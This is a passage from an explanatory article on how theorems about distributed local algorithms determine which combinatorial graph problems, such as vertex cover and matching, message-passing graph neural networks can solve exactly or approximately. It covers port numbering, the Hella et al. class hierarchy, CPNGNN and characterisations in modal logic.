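# What distributed local algorithms show about the combinatorial problems graph neural networks can solve

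## What are message-passing graph neural networks and distributed local algorithms?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. For example, the nodes might be the atoms of a molecule and the edges its bonds. A distributed local algorithm, an older idea from theoretical computer science, is a program that runs on every computer in a network at once. Neighbouring computers exchange messages, and the program finishes after a fixed number of rounds, however large the network is. In a message-passing graph neural network ("graph network" from here on), the nodes of the input graph exchange vectors in much the same way, so theorems about local algorithms also apply to graph networks. For several well-known problems, these theorems establish whether a graph network can find an exact solution, only an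 approximate one, or neither.

### One layer of a graph network

A four-node graph from *Distributed Algorithms 2020* (Hirvonen and Suomela, 2020) illustrates most of the definitions. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, and node d is joined only to a. Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them, and the degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. Here a has degree 3, b and c have degree 2, and d has degree 1. The largest degree in a graph is its maximum degree, Δ.

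A graph network starts with a vector of numbers at each node, called the node's features. In applications, the features describe the object the node represents, for example by giving an atom's chemical element. When only the shape of the graph matters, the features are usually the node's degree in "one-hot" form, which has a 1 in the position that matches the degree and 0 elsewhere. With Δ = 3, node d starts with (1, 0, 0), nodes b and c with (0, 1, 0), and node a with (0, 0, 1).

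The network then replaces these vectors layer by layer. Write hₖ(v) for the vector of node v after layer k, and N(v) for the neighbours of v. A layer, in the form that Sato (2020) gives in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, is

hₖ(v) = Uₖ( hₖ₋₁(v), Aₖ {{ hₖ₋₁(u) : u ∈ N(v) }} )

The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection in which repetitions count, so {{2, 2, 1}} differs from {{2, 1}}. The aggregation Aₖ condenses the neighbours' vectors into one. The update Uₖ combines the result with v's own previous vector, typically by multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and every node uses the same ones. *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) still defines graph networks this way and counts most standard architectures as special cases.

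Aₖ must ignore order, since a multiset has none. Sum, mean and maximum are common choices, and they keep different amounts of information. The neighbours of a have degrees 2, 2 and 1. The sum of their one-hot vectors is (1, 2, 0), a complete count. The mean is (1/3, 2/3, 0), which records proportions, but node a can still recover the count because its own vector contains its degree. The position-by-position maximum is (1, 1, 0), which records that degrees 1 and 2 both occur but not how often. The encoding also matters. If the nodes had started from the plain numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1, the sum would be 5 at both a (2 + 2 + 1) and b (3 + 2), though the two multisets differ.

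Most of the theory allows Aₖ and Uₖ to be any functions. This makes negative results stronger because, as Loukas (2019) points out in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, a limit that holds for layers of unlimited power also holds for real layers.

### Machines that exchange messages

*Weak Models of Distributed Computing, with Connections to Modal Logic* (Hella, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2012) defines a distributed algorithm as a state machine, with an identical copy at every node of a graph. The copies run in synchronised rounds. In each round, a copy sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs, and computes a new state from its old state and the messages it received. It halts when it reaches a stopping state, and that state is the node's output. The graph is both the communication network and the input to the problem.

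A distributed algorithm matches the layer equation almost exactly, with the state as the vector, a round as a layer, and the neighbour's current vector as the message. Loukas prints the two procedures as parallel pseudocode. One difference is that a graph network of the form above broadcasts, sending the same vector to every neighbour, while a distributed algorithm may send a different message along each edge. If nodes have names, broadcasting is not a restriction, because a node can pack the separate messages into one and each neighbour can pick out its own part. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adopts broadcasting for that reason. Without names, broadcasting is a restriction because the neighbours cannot tell which part is theirs.

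A distributed algorithm is local if its number of rounds does not depend on the number of nodes. Suomela (2013), in *Survey of Local Algorithms*, lets that number depend on parameters of the family of graphs, such as Δ, and calls it the local horizon. The name fits, because information moves one edge per round. Before the first round a node's state depends on its own input alone. If after k − 1 rounds every state depends only on what lies within k − 1 steps, then after one more exchange with the neighbours it depends only on what lies within k steps. Replace "round" by "layer" and "state" by "vector" and the argument holds for a graph network. After L layers, as after L rounds, nothing more than L steps away can have affected a node's output. (Some graph networks add a final "readout" that pools the vectors of all nodes. The argument does not cover those, and the networks in question here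 produce one output per node without a readout.)

The converse also holds when nodes have unique names. Rozhoň (2023) sketches the proof in *Invitation to Local Algorithms*. Every node forwards everything it has received so far, so after t rounds it holds a map of its surroundings out to t steps and can apply any function to that map. A t-round algorithm is therefore equivalent to a function from such maps to outputs. The map omits edges between nodes that are both exactly t steps away. On the four-node graph, b and c are both two steps from d. Information about a reaches d in round 1 and information about b and c in round 2, but information about the edge between b and c arrives only in round 3.

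Without names, d can determine less about the graph. After three rounds, the messages reaching d show that a has two other neighbours of degree 2, each with a further neighbour of degree 2. But d cannot determine whether these two nodes, b and c, are neighbours of each other or each have some other neighbour further out. It can only assemble the information it has received into a tree, called its local view, in which the same node may appear several times.

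### Problems with many acceptable answers

Hella and colleagues define a graph problem as a rule that assigns to each graph a set of solutions, where a solution gives every node a label from some fixed finite set. An algorithm solves the problem if it outputs any one of the graph's solutions. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019) apply this definition to graph neural networks in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*. A type of network solves a problem if, for every Δ, one setting of the weights produces a solution on every graph with maximum degree at most Δ. The weights may depend on Δ but not on the size of the graph.

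Four problems come up throughout the subject. For each, the table gives the condition a solution must meet, an optimal solution on the four-node graph, and a worse solution that also meets the condition.

| Problem | Condition | Best answer | A poorer answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum vertex cover | every edge has an endpoint in the set | {a, b} or {a, c} | {b, c, d} | 3/2 |
| Minimum dominating set | every node outside the set has a neighbour in it | {a} | {b, d} | 2 |
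| Maximum matching | no two chosen edges share a node | edges ad and bc | edge ab | 2 |
| Maximum independent set | no edge has both endpoints in the set | {b, d} or {c, d} | {a} | 2 |

The last column compares the sizes of the poorer answer and the best answer by dividing the larger by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 is optimal. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if its answers are within a factor of α of the best on every graph in question. Choosing every node gives a vertex cover with ratio 2 on the four-node graph. On a star, which has one centre joined to Δ leaves, it gives a vertex cover of Δ + 1 nodes, although the centre alone is enough. The approximation ratio of the algorithm that always chooses every node is therefore at least Δ + 1.

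Edge ab is also a maximal matching (no further edge can be added) that is not maximum. The nodes left out of a vertex cover always form an independent set, but a good approximation ratio for one problem does not guarantee a good ratio for the other, as Hirvonen and Suomela ask their readers to show. On the four-node graph, a cover of all four nodes is within a factor of 2 of the smallest cover, while the independent set it leaves is empty.

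Most work on graph networks has concentrated on two other kinds of task. In one of them, node classification, each node has one correct label. A minimum vertex cover of the four-node graph, however, can include either b or c, but not both, so whether b's label is correct depends on c's. The nodes' outputs therefore have to be judged together.

The other familiar task is telling two graphs apart, and graph networks are known to fail on some pairs. Sato gives the example of the carbon skeletons of two molecules, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have 20 nodes, all of degree 3, so every node in either graph starts with the same vector, receives three copies of it, and ends with the same vector as every other node. For some graph problems, this failure does no harm. Each skeleton has 30 edges and each node covers 3 of them, so any vertex cover needs at least 10 nodes, and choosing all 20 is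 within a factor of 2 of the minimum on both graphs.

The machines in the distributed model can compute for any length of time between rounds, so they are limited by missing information about the rest of the graph rather than by running time. Sato and colleagues describe dominating set, vertex cover and matching all as NP-hard, but this is a slip for matching, since ordinary algorithms find a maximum matching in polynomial time.

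### What a node has to start with

In distributed computing, a node "knows" a fact when its state determines that fact. The problems that nodes can solve depend considerably on what they know before the first round, and there are five main cases of this initial knowledge.

At minimum, a node starts out knowing only its degree, the number of neighbours it has. Hella and colleagues note that if nodes start without their degrees and ignore repeated messages, they can never detect much more than whether they have any neighbours. A network is anonymous if its nodes start with no names and all run the same program.

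Port numbers let a node treat its neighbours differently. Each node numbers its edges from 1 up to its degree. In the textbook's drawing, port 3 of node a leads to port 1 of node d. The numbering is consistent if port 1 of d leads back to port 3 of a, and likewise for every other edge. One pass over the edges is enough to produce a consistent numbering, but the numbering is arbitrary, so an algorithm has to succeed whichever one it gets.

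A node may also start with a colour. In a proper colouring, neighbours always have different colours, so the triangle in the four-node graph requires at least three colours. A weak 2-colouring requires only that every node have at least one neighbour of the other colour, so we can colour a black and the other nodes white. Every graph without isolated nodes has a weak 2-colouring, and a breadth-first search finds one in linear time. The search goes through the whole graph, so it is preprocessing and does not count towards the network's layers.

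Unique identifiers are much stronger. Hirvonen and Suomela define them as distinct whole numbers between 1 and nᶜ, where n is the number of nodes in the graph and c is a constant. The LOCAL model, the standard setting of the field, has synchronous rounds, unique identifiers, messages of unlimited size and unlimited computation. Loukas observes that attributes can replace identifiers if each node's attributes are unique within every neighbourhood that contains it.

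The last case is random bits, which can almost substitute for identifiers. Rozhoň calculates that if each of n nodes draws a random number from 1 to nᶜ, the chance that any two nodes draw the same number is at most n²/nᶜ. For a thousand nodes and c = 4, that is at most one in a million.

### Why the degree has a bound

Most of these results assume bounded degree, meaning that Δ stays fixed as the number of nodes grows. Sato and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that atoms in molecules have at most four bonds and that a router has a limited number of sockets. The assumption fits social networks poorly, because a few of their nodes have enormous numbers of neighbours.

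The mathematical reason is that a bound on the degree leaves only finitely many situations a node can be in. With one layer, Δ = 3 and degrees as the only features, a node is either isolated or has one, two or three neighbours, whose degrees form one of 3, 6 or 10 possible multisets respectively. That makes 20 situations, so a one-layer network is in effect a table with 20 rows. More layers make the table longer, but its length never depends on the size of the graph. Suomela concludes more generally that, with bounded degree and inputs of bounded size, each node sends and processes a constant number of bits, so a local algorithm makes no real use of its unlimited messages and computation. Vectors of fixed length can therefore hold everything the algorithm needs. This no longer holds when nodes have identifiers, because identifiers get longer as the graph grows.

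Dropping the bound can only make the problems harder, so the negative results survive without it. The positive ones need a separate look.

### Two literatures that met in 2019

Angluin began the study of anonymous networks in 1980 and proved that a deterministic algorithm without identifiers cannot find the centre of a graph. Linial's *Distributive Graph Algorithms* (1987) allowed nodes unlimited messages and instantaneous computation, leaving distance as the only constraint. The 1992 journal version, *Locality in distributed graph algorithms*, became the standard reference for the LOCAL model. Its best-known result is that some simple tasks on a cycle need a number of rounds that grows, extremely slowly, with the length of the cycle. In 1995 Naor and Stockmeyer found the first nontrivial tasks solvable in a constant number of rounds, including weak 2-colouring of graphs with only odd degrees,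 but few others were found over the next decade. According to Hella and colleagues, local algorithms for vertex covers, matchings, dominating sets and many other problems appeared from about 2005, nearly all of them approximations or special cases.

Neural networks for graphs developed separately from distributed local algorithms. Sato traces them to two papers from 1997. The name "graph neural network" dates from 2005, and the description in terms of message passing from 2017. Sato and colleagues made the first explicit link in 2019 by proving that several classes of graph network solve exactly the same problems as matching classes of local algorithm. Loukas connected graph networks to the LOCAL model in parallel, under different assumptions. Sato and colleagues fix the number of layers and give the nodes at most port numbers and colours, whereas Loukas gives the nodes identifiers and lets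 the number of layers and the vector length grow with the graph. Finding a vertex cover guaranteed to be less than twice the size of the smallest one is impossible in the first setting, but possible in the second with very large computational resources.

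## Which distributed model does each kind of graph network match?

Sato and colleagues sort graph networks into three classes, according to what a node can tell about the vectors it receives. In a multiset network, a node receives its neighbours' vectors as a multiset, as in the general layer equation with Aₖ and Uₖ. Most of the best-known architectures are multiset networks, including GCN (graph convolutional network), GAT (graph attention network), GIN (graph isomorphism network) and the version of GraphSAGE that averages the neighbours' vectors. In a set network, such as the version of GraphSAGE that takes a maximum, two neighbours with equal vectors count as one.

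A port-numbered network also uses a consistent port numbering. Let u₁ be the neighbour at port 1 of node v, let q₁ be the number that u₁ gives to the same edge, and so on for the other ports. If fₖ stands for the aggregation and the update together, a layer is

hₖ(v) = fₖ( hₖ₋₁(v), hₖ₋₁(u₁), q₁, hₖ₋₁(u₂), q₂, … )

with one vector and one number for each port up to Δ, and a filler symbol for any port that v lacks.

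Each class of graph network matches a class of local algorithm defined by Hella and colleagues. In the names of their classes, the first letter shows whether a node receives a set (S), a multiset (M), or a vector with one entry per port (V). The second letter shows whether it sends one broadcast to all neighbours (B) or a vector with a separate message for each port (V). A c after these letters means that the port numbering is consistent, and (1) restricts the class to local algorithms.

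Sato and colleagues prove that if node features can take only finitely many values, set networks solve exactly the graph problems in SB(1), multiset networks exactly those in MB(1), and port-numbered networks exactly those in VVc(1).

Here, a class of networks "solves" a problem if suitable weights exist for each Δ. If the network uses ports, those weights must work with every consistent port numbering. A NeurIPS reviewer of Sato and colleagues' paper objected that this offers no straightforward way to find the right weights. The objection is correct, and the theorem doesn't address how to find them. The theorem also describes whole classes of networks rather than individual architectures. GCN is a multiset network, so it can't solve any problem outside MB(1), but it may well fail on problems inside MB(1) that other multiset networks solve.

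### From network to algorithm and back

A network is easy to turn into a distributed algorithm because each layer is already a round. If the network uses ports, each node attaches the number i to the copy of its vector that it sends through port i. The conversion needs no assumption about the features, because the machines in the distributed model may send and compute anything. Every impossibility result for local algorithms therefore holds for the corresponding networks, whatever their weights. Set networks are a special case of multiset networks, which are a special case of port-numbered networks, so a limit on VVc(1) applies to all three.

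The converse is harder for port-numbered networks, because each node broadcasts one vector to all its neighbours, while an algorithm in VVc(1) may send a different message through each port. Sato and colleagues solve this by putting all the messages in that one vector. After each layer, a node's vector consists of Δ + 1 blocks, one message for each of the ports 1 to Δ followed by the node's own state. A neighbour receives the whole vector and picks out the block meant for it, using the sender's port number, which it also receives.

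In the four-node graph, port 3 of a leads to port 1 of d. With Δ = 3, a's vector has four blocks. Node d receives all four together with the number q₁ = 3, so it reads the third block, which holds the message meant for it. The layer's function then computes d's new state and the messages d sends next, exactly as the algorithm would. In the first layer, the starting vectors hold only features, so d computes a's first message from a's features and the number 3. By induction, the blocks match the algorithm's messages and states in every round, so the final labels also match.

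In multiset and set networks, a node's vector can be just its state. No bundling is needed, because a broadcasting algorithm sends every neighbour the same message. The receiving node applies the algorithm's message rule to each vector it gets, which turns a multiset of states into a multiset of messages, or a set of states into a set of messages.

The theorem needs its assumptions only for this converse. The bound on the degree fixes the number of blocks in a vector and the number of arguments of fₖ. Together with finite features, it also lets vectors of fixed length hold every state and message. We must be free to choose any fₖ because the algorithm's own rule can be any function, even one that requires a long search between two rounds. A real network builds fₖ from matrices and simple nonlinear functions, so it remains to show that these are enough.

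### Building the functions from ordinary layers

For multiset networks, a sum is enough. Suppose a node's vector can take K different values in some layer, and encode these in one-hot form. The sum over the neighbours is then a complete list of K counts, such as (1, 2, 0) at node a of the four-node graph. What remains is to turn a node's own code and its list of counts into the right new code, and a multilayer perceptron can do this exactly. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function after each, here ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The expression

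Bₘ(x) = ReLU(x − m + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − m − 1)

equals 1 when x = m and 0 at every other whole number, so it tests whether a count is exactly m. To recognise the situation of node a, add up four tests and subtract 3:

ReLU( [own degree is 3] + B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + B₀(x₃) − 3 )

The result is 1 if all four tests succeed and 0 otherwise. For Δ = 3, a perceptron with one such unit for each of the 20 possible situations outputs a new one-hot code of length 20, and the next layer can repeat the process on that code. In the last layer, another matrix maps each situation to its label.

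The method is complete but very wasteful. For Δ = 3, the number of situations that a multiset network can distinguish is 20 after one layer, 286 after two, 52,394 after three and nearly two billion after four. A proof that suitable weights exist therefore doesn't mean that the network would be practical to build.

For port-numbered networks, Sato and colleagues propose an architecture called CPNGNN (consistent port numbering graph neural network). Its layer joins all the incoming vectors and port numbers end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix of weights. For Δ = 3 it reads

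hₖ(v) = ReLU( Wₖ · concat( hₖ₋₁(v), hₖ₋₁(u₁), q₁, hₖ₋₁(u₂), q₂, hₖ₋₁(u₃), q₃ ) )

After the last layer, a multilayer perceptron converts each node's vector into one score per label, and the node outputs the label with the highest score.

CPNGNN can solve every problem that any port-numbered network can solve. The proof sets every Wₖ to the identity matrix, so the layers only collect information. All the entries are non-negative whole numbers, so ReLU does not change them. After L layers, the vector of v contains the complete local view of v to depth L, including port numbers. There are finitely many local views, so the correct label is a function on a finite set of vectors. By a standard approximation theorem, some perceptron comes within 1/3 of this function, which is close enough that the correct label still has the highest score. This final perceptron has to contain the entire algorithm,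 and here too the vectors grow fast. With Δ = 3 and one-hot degrees, their length goes from 3 to 15, 63 and 255, multiplying by roughly Δ + 1 at each layer.

### Choosing one leaf of a star

A small problem shows what port numbers add. If the input graph is a star, the network must select exactly one leaf, which can be any of them. On all other graphs, every output counts as correct.

In a star with three leaves, a multiset network starts each leaf with the degree vector (1, 0, 0) and the centre with (0, 0, 1). Each leaf's only neighbour is the centre, so in the first layer all three leaves apply the same function to the same two vectors and get equal results. The same thing happens in every later layer. The network therefore selects all three leaves or none of them when it assigns labels, regardless of its weights, size or number of layers.

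With port numbers, one layer of CPNGNN is enough. The centre numbers its edges 1, 2 and 3. Each leaf has one port and receives the centre's number for their shared edge as q₁. A node can then select itself if it has degree 1 and q₁ = 1. One row of the weight matrix can express this rule, with weight 2 on the first entry of the node's own vector, −1 on q₁ and 0 everywhere else. The three leaves get ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 and ReLU(2 − 3) = 0. The centre's first entry is 0, so it gets ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The same weights work on any star with at least two leaves and under any port numbering, although the numbering determines which leaf is selected.

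Sato and colleagues also tested whether training finds such a rule. They trained a two-layer CPNGNN on the three-leaf star with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded choices more likely. The network sampled nodes with learned probabilities and received a reward of 1 for selecting exactly one leaf and −1 otherwise. After 10,000 iterations, CPNGNN solved the problem in all ten trials, each run with a different random seed, while GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT never learned to solve it.

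The failures follow from the theory, so the informative result is CPNGNN's success. That success is modest, because CPNGNN was trained and tested on the same star. A reviewer called the choice of REINFORCE "quite problematic" without explaining why. One possible difficulty is that random choices make the comparison less clear. If each leaf selects itself independently with probability 1/3, exactly one leaf is selected with probability 4/9. A multiset network can learn to do this, but it cannot reliably select exactly one leaf, because 4/9 is the highest probability that three identical leaves can achieve by independent choices.

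### Seven classes and four levels

Hella and colleagues consider three ways of receiving messages and two ways of sending them, which makes six classes, and VVc makes seven. Some inclusions between the classes are obvious, since a node can always ignore information. Others are far from obvious. It is unclear at first whether nodes that can number only their incoming messages (VB) are stronger or weaker than nodes that can number only their outgoing ones and lose repetitions as well (SV). It turns out that the seven classes form a single line with four levels:

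SB ⊊ MB = VB ⊊ SV = MV = VV ⊊ VVc

The sign ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left, and more. The same relations hold if every algorithm must finish in a constant number of rounds.

| Level | Port numbers that help | Matching graph network | A problem out of reach one level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB | none | set network | (lowest level) |
| MB = VB | none | multiset network | is the number of odd-degree neighbours odd? |
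| SV = MV = VV | outgoing | none of the three | select one leaf of a star |
| VVc | both, consistently | port-numbered network | avoid equal labels everywhere on certain regular graphs |

Hella and colleagues used node degrees as the only features. They note that the order stays the same if nodes have other features too, as long as those features take finitely many values.

MB is larger than SB because some problems require counting neighbours of the same kind. Take three nodes x, y and z of degree 3. Join x to y through a node of degree 2, join y to z through another, and attach leaves: two at x, one at y and two at z. A set network cannot distinguish x from y with any number of layers, because each has both leaves and degree-2 nodes as neighbours, the leaves all look alike, and so do the degree-2 nodes. But x has two neighbours of odd degree and y has only one, so a multiset network can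 give them different outputs after a single layer.

MB = VB means that numbering the incoming messages adds no computational power if senders can only broadcast. An algorithm in VB takes numbered messages but must work for every numbering, so a node that receives a multiset can choose its own. Every node broadcasts the full history of its messages, and the receiver sorts these histories alphabetically and numbers them in that order. If two histories are equal, the two senders have sent the same messages so far, so their order doesn't matter. If the histories diverge later, sorting fixes their order without changing the earlier rounds. The simulation takes no extra rounds, but the messages become much longer, and Hella and colleagues leave open whether this is necessary. The same argument proves MV = VV. It does not extend to VVc, because the numbering a node chooses for its incoming edges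 need not agree with the outgoing numbers.

The equality SV = MV was the hardest to prove. In SV, a node receives its messages as a set, so it cannot tell how many neighbours sent the same message. An SV algorithm can still simulate an MV algorithm by first running a preliminary phase, in which every node repeatedly sends everything it has learned so far, along with its degree and, through each port i, the number i. Hella and colleagues prove that after about 2Δ rounds, no node receives the same message from two neighbours. Each node then attaches what it sent in this phase to every message of the simulated algorithm. This makes all the messages that reach a node distinct, so the set contains the same information as the multiset.

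The proof counts look-alikes, meaning nodes with the same history. Suppose that v still receives equal messages from two neighbours u and w in some round, and that k neighbours of v, possibly including u and w, look like u. In the round before, v sent these k neighbours different port numbers. Since their histories are equal, each of them must have received all k numbers, so each has k neighbours that look like v. Let s be one of these k neighbours of v. One round before that, s sent different port numbers to its k neighbours that look like v. Since v has the same history as they do, v also received k different port numbers from neighbours that look like s. But u and w sent v the same port number, so v must have at least k + 1 such neighbours. Going back two rounds therefore adds another look-alike neighbour. After 2Δ rounds, v would need more than Δ neighbours, which is impossible.

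The problem of selecting one leaf of a star can be solved in SV but not in MB. In SV, the centre sends the number i through port i, and the leaf that receives 1 selects itself. Nodes that can only broadcast cannot select a single leaf, even if they number their incoming messages.

VVc can solve problems that VV cannot because its port numbering is consistent. One such problem is to output any labelling in which at least two nodes differ, on a connected graph where every node has degree 3 and there is no perfect matching, that is, no set of edges that meets every node exactly once. Without consistency, the ports can be numbered so that every node sends from its port i into port i of some neighbour, though it may receive at port i from a different one. All nodes then look alike and give the same output. A consistent numbering cannot make all nodes look alike on this graph. If it did, port i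 would lead to the same port F(i) at every node, and port F(i) would lead back to port i. Because the number of ports is odd, at least one port i would have to lead to port i. The edges numbered i at both ends would then form a perfect matching, which the graph does not have. Some nodes must therefore have different lists of far-end port numbers, and a node can compare its list with those of its neighbours in two rounds.

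Hella and colleagues acknowledge that the problems separating the levels are artificial, and they ask for natural ones. They also point out that an MB(1) algorithm can find a vertex cover of at most twice the minimum size without port numbers. So for at least one important problem, port-numbered networks achieve no better approximation ratio than multiset networks, despite their extra power.

### How many rounds counting is worth

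Of these simulations, only the one used to prove that SV = MV needs extra rounds. *Ability to Count Is Worth Θ(Δ) Rounds* (Lempiäinen, 2015) showed that these are unavoidable. A more careful version of the simulation needs 2Δ − 2 extra rounds, and for every Δ of at least 2 there is a graph on which no algorithm in SV can do it with fewer. In that graph, one node receives identical messages from two of its neighbours in each of the first 2Δ − 2 rounds.

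Lempiäinen's graph is a tree, and its port numbering creates the difficulty. He works outwards from the root, giving each new edge the smallest numbers still free, with a slight change between even and odd levels. Two of the root's neighbours then have very similar surroundings. To tell them apart, an algorithm has to follow a path from each, with matching port numbers, until only one path can continue. The numbers on such a path can increase only slowly. For Δ = 5, one shortest path has the numbers 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. Each increase of Δ by 1 adds two steps to the path, and so two rounds to the algorithm.

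Lempiäinen also shows that algorithms in SV cannot always avoid these extra rounds by solving the problems of MV directly instead of through the simulation. The proof uses a graph problem that takes one round if nodes can count equal messages and at least Δ rounds if they cannot. *Bisimulation and Modal Logic in Distributed Computing* (Lempiäinen, 2016), a talk about the later conference version, gives the bound as Δ − 1. With either bound, the number of extra rounds grows in proportion to the degree.

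For graph networks, the result applies when messages carry the sender's port number. A network that sums messages can then count equal ones in a single layer, while one that takes their maximum needs a number of layers that grows with Δ. Without port numbers, the comparison is between MB and SB, and adding layers cannot compensate for being unable to count.

### The same classes as logical formulas

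Hella and colleagues also describe each constant-round class by a type of logic, which gives a compact way to write what a network computes. For multiset networks, this is graded modal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each node of a graph. The basic formula Dᵢ means "this node has degree i". Larger formulas are built using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a counting operator. The formula ◇≥k φ is true at a node if at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ. Basic modal logic is the special case in which k is always 1, so a formula can express that some neighbour satisfies φ but not how many do.

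The question whether a node has an odd number of odd-degree neighbours can serve as an example. For Δ = 3, let φ be D₁ ∨ D₃, which means that a node's degree is odd. The answer is yes exactly where this formula is true:

( ◇≥1 φ ∧ ¬ ◇≥2 φ ) ∨ ◇≥3 φ

The left part covers nodes with exactly one such neighbour, and the right part covers nodes with three.

Graded modal logic captures MB(1), and basic modal logic captures SB(1). This means that for every problem in the class and each Δ, some formula is true at exactly the nodes of a valid solution, and that a local algorithm in the class can evaluate any such formula. Problems with more than two labels need several formulas. The number of rounds corresponds to how deeply the ◇ operators are nested, since each nested ◇ refers to nodes one step further away. The formula above has depth 1, so one round of messages is enough to evaluate it.

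An algorithm can evaluate a formula by having each node keep a list of the truth values it has worked out so far for parts of the formula. In each round, the node broadcasts its list, counts the neighbours that report each part as true, and fills in the parts one level deeper. To convert an algorithm into formulas, one writes, for each state s and round t, a formula that is true at a node when the node is in state s after round t. A node's state depends on its previous state and on how many neighbours sent each message, and the logic can express both. The bound on the degree keeps the number of different formulas finite even when the algorithm has infinitely many states.

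For port-numbered networks, the logic has a separate ◇ operator for each pair of port numbers, so a formula can refer to the neighbour whose port 1 leads to port 3. Counting is then unnecessary, because at most one neighbour fits each description. In logical terms, Lempiäinen's result is that any formula that counts can be rewritten to refer to outgoing port numbers instead, but in general its nesting depth must grow by at least Δ − 1.

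A short formula for a problem also translates directly into a multiset network of ordinary size that solves it. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) adapts a construction from 2020 that gives every part of the formula one position in the node's vector, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let σ(x) be x cut off below at 0 and above at 1. Then "not x" is σ(1 − x), "x and y" is σ(x + y − 1), and "at least k neighbours satisfy x" is σ(S − k + 1), where S is the sum of x over the neighbours. For k = 2, the last expression gives 0 for sums of 0 and 1, and 1 for sums of 2 or more. The parity formula needs about ten positions, whereas the table of one-hot codes needs a unit for each of 20 situations after the first layer and 286 after the second.

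### What remains true without a degree bound

The theorem of Hella and colleagues gives a separate formula for each Δ. The parity formula must include counts up to 3 when Δ = 3 and up to 100 when Δ = 100, and no single formula covers every degree. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, call such results non-uniform. A uniform result requires one formula, or one network with fixed weights, that works for all graphs.

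Cuenca Grau and colleagues obtain an exact uniform match by limiting how far a network can count. They call an aggregation bounded if, for some number k, it treats any vector that occurs more than k times as if it occurred exactly k times. Examples are the maximum, with k = 1, and the sum of the k largest values in each position. With no limit on the degree, networks with bounded aggregation compute exactly what graded modal logic can express, and networks that ignore repetitions compute exactly what basic modal logic can express. Nodes here start with labels from a finite set rather than with their degrees, which could take infinitely many values.

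This is again because a node's vector can take only finitely many values. If it can take N values in one layer and the aggregation counts up to k, then it can take at most N·(k + 1)ᴺ values in the next layer, however many neighbours the node has, so the network is still in effect a finite table. The bounded-degree theory is a special case. On graphs of maximum degree Δ, no vector can occur more than Δ times among a node's neighbours, so every aggregation is bounded with k = Δ.

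Sum and mean are not bounded, and they let networks compute more properties. Suppose every node is red or blue. One layer can subtract the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones and apply ReLU, and the result is positive exactly when most neighbours are red. If degrees are unlimited, no formula of graded modal logic or first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all nodes" and "there is a node") is true at exactly these nodes. Luo and Virtema review what is known about such networks. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that graded modal logic can express every first-order property that a network without a readout can compute. In 2024 Benedikt and colleagues, and separately Grohe, added forms of arithmetic to the logic to match the networks that compute properties it cannot express.

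*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) leaves both the degree and the aggregation unrestricted and limits the network's behaviour instead. Suppose that adding nodes, edges or labels to the graph never changes the network's answer at a node from yes to no. Any such network is equivalent to a formula of graded modal logic without negation. If merging nodes also never changes a yes to a no, the formula does not need counting either, and a network with maximum aggregation can compute it. The proof uses the fact that any infinite collection of trees of limited height contains one tree that fits inside another. Only finitely many smallest trees can therefore trigger a yes, and a formula can list them.

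These uniform results concern networks that answer one yes-or-no question at each node, while a graph problem usually has many valid solutions. The results still apply, since a network with bounded aggregation can solve a graph problem on graphs of every degree exactly when a single formula of graded modal logic defines a valid solution on each of them. For example, "this node has at least one neighbour" defines a vertex cover of every graph. On a star, however, that cover is Δ + 1 times the size of the smallest one, so a uniform formula does not guarantee a good approximation ratio.

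## Why can identical-looking nodes not be given different outputs?

A multiset network must treat all the leaves of a star alike, and the same argument applies to any two nodes with the same local view. On some graphs, all nodes have the same local view, even with port numbers.

### Nodes with the same local view

The local view of a node v to depth t is a tree with one position for each walk of at most t steps that starts at v. A walk moves along edges and may turn back. Each position is labelled with the features of the node where the walk ends. On the four-node graph, a walk from d must first go to a, and from there it can go to b, c or back to d. The view of d to depth 2 therefore has a root, one child and three grandchildren. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau call this tree an unravelling. For port-numbered networks, each edge of the tree is also labelled with the port numbers at its two ends.

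Suppose that two nodes v and w, in the same graph or different graphs, have equal views to depth t, meaning that their trees match if we ignore the order of the branches. Then they have equal vectors after t layers, whatever the weights. The proof is by induction on t.

For t = 0, the view contains only the node's features, so the starting vectors are equal. Now assume the claim for t, and let v and w have equal views to depth t + 1. Their views to depth t are then equal, so hₜ(v) = hₜ(w). Because the trees match, we can also pair each neighbour of v with a neighbour of w that has the same view to depth t. By assumption, paired neighbours have equal vectors after t layers, so v and w receive the same multiset of vectors. Both nodes apply the same function to the same inputs, so hₜ₊₁(v) = hₜ₊₁(w).

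With port numbers, the matching pairs the neighbour at port i of v with the neighbour at port i of w, and the port numbers at the neighbours' ends of these edges also agree. The layer's function therefore receives the same arguments in the same order. Distributed algorithms may send different messages through different ports, but the proof still applies because each message depends only on the sender's state and port number. The proof holds for any functions and for vectors of any length. If nodes start with unique identifiers or random values, the proof already fails at t = 0.

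On the four-node graph, b and c each have degree 2, and each is joined to a and to the other. Without port numbers, their views agree to every depth, so a multiset network must give them the same output. Every minimum vertex cover contains exactly one of them, so no multiset network can find a minimum vertex cover. A port-numbered network can find one on this graph because a's edges to b and c have different port numbers, which b and c receive in the first layer.

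### Lifts of a graph

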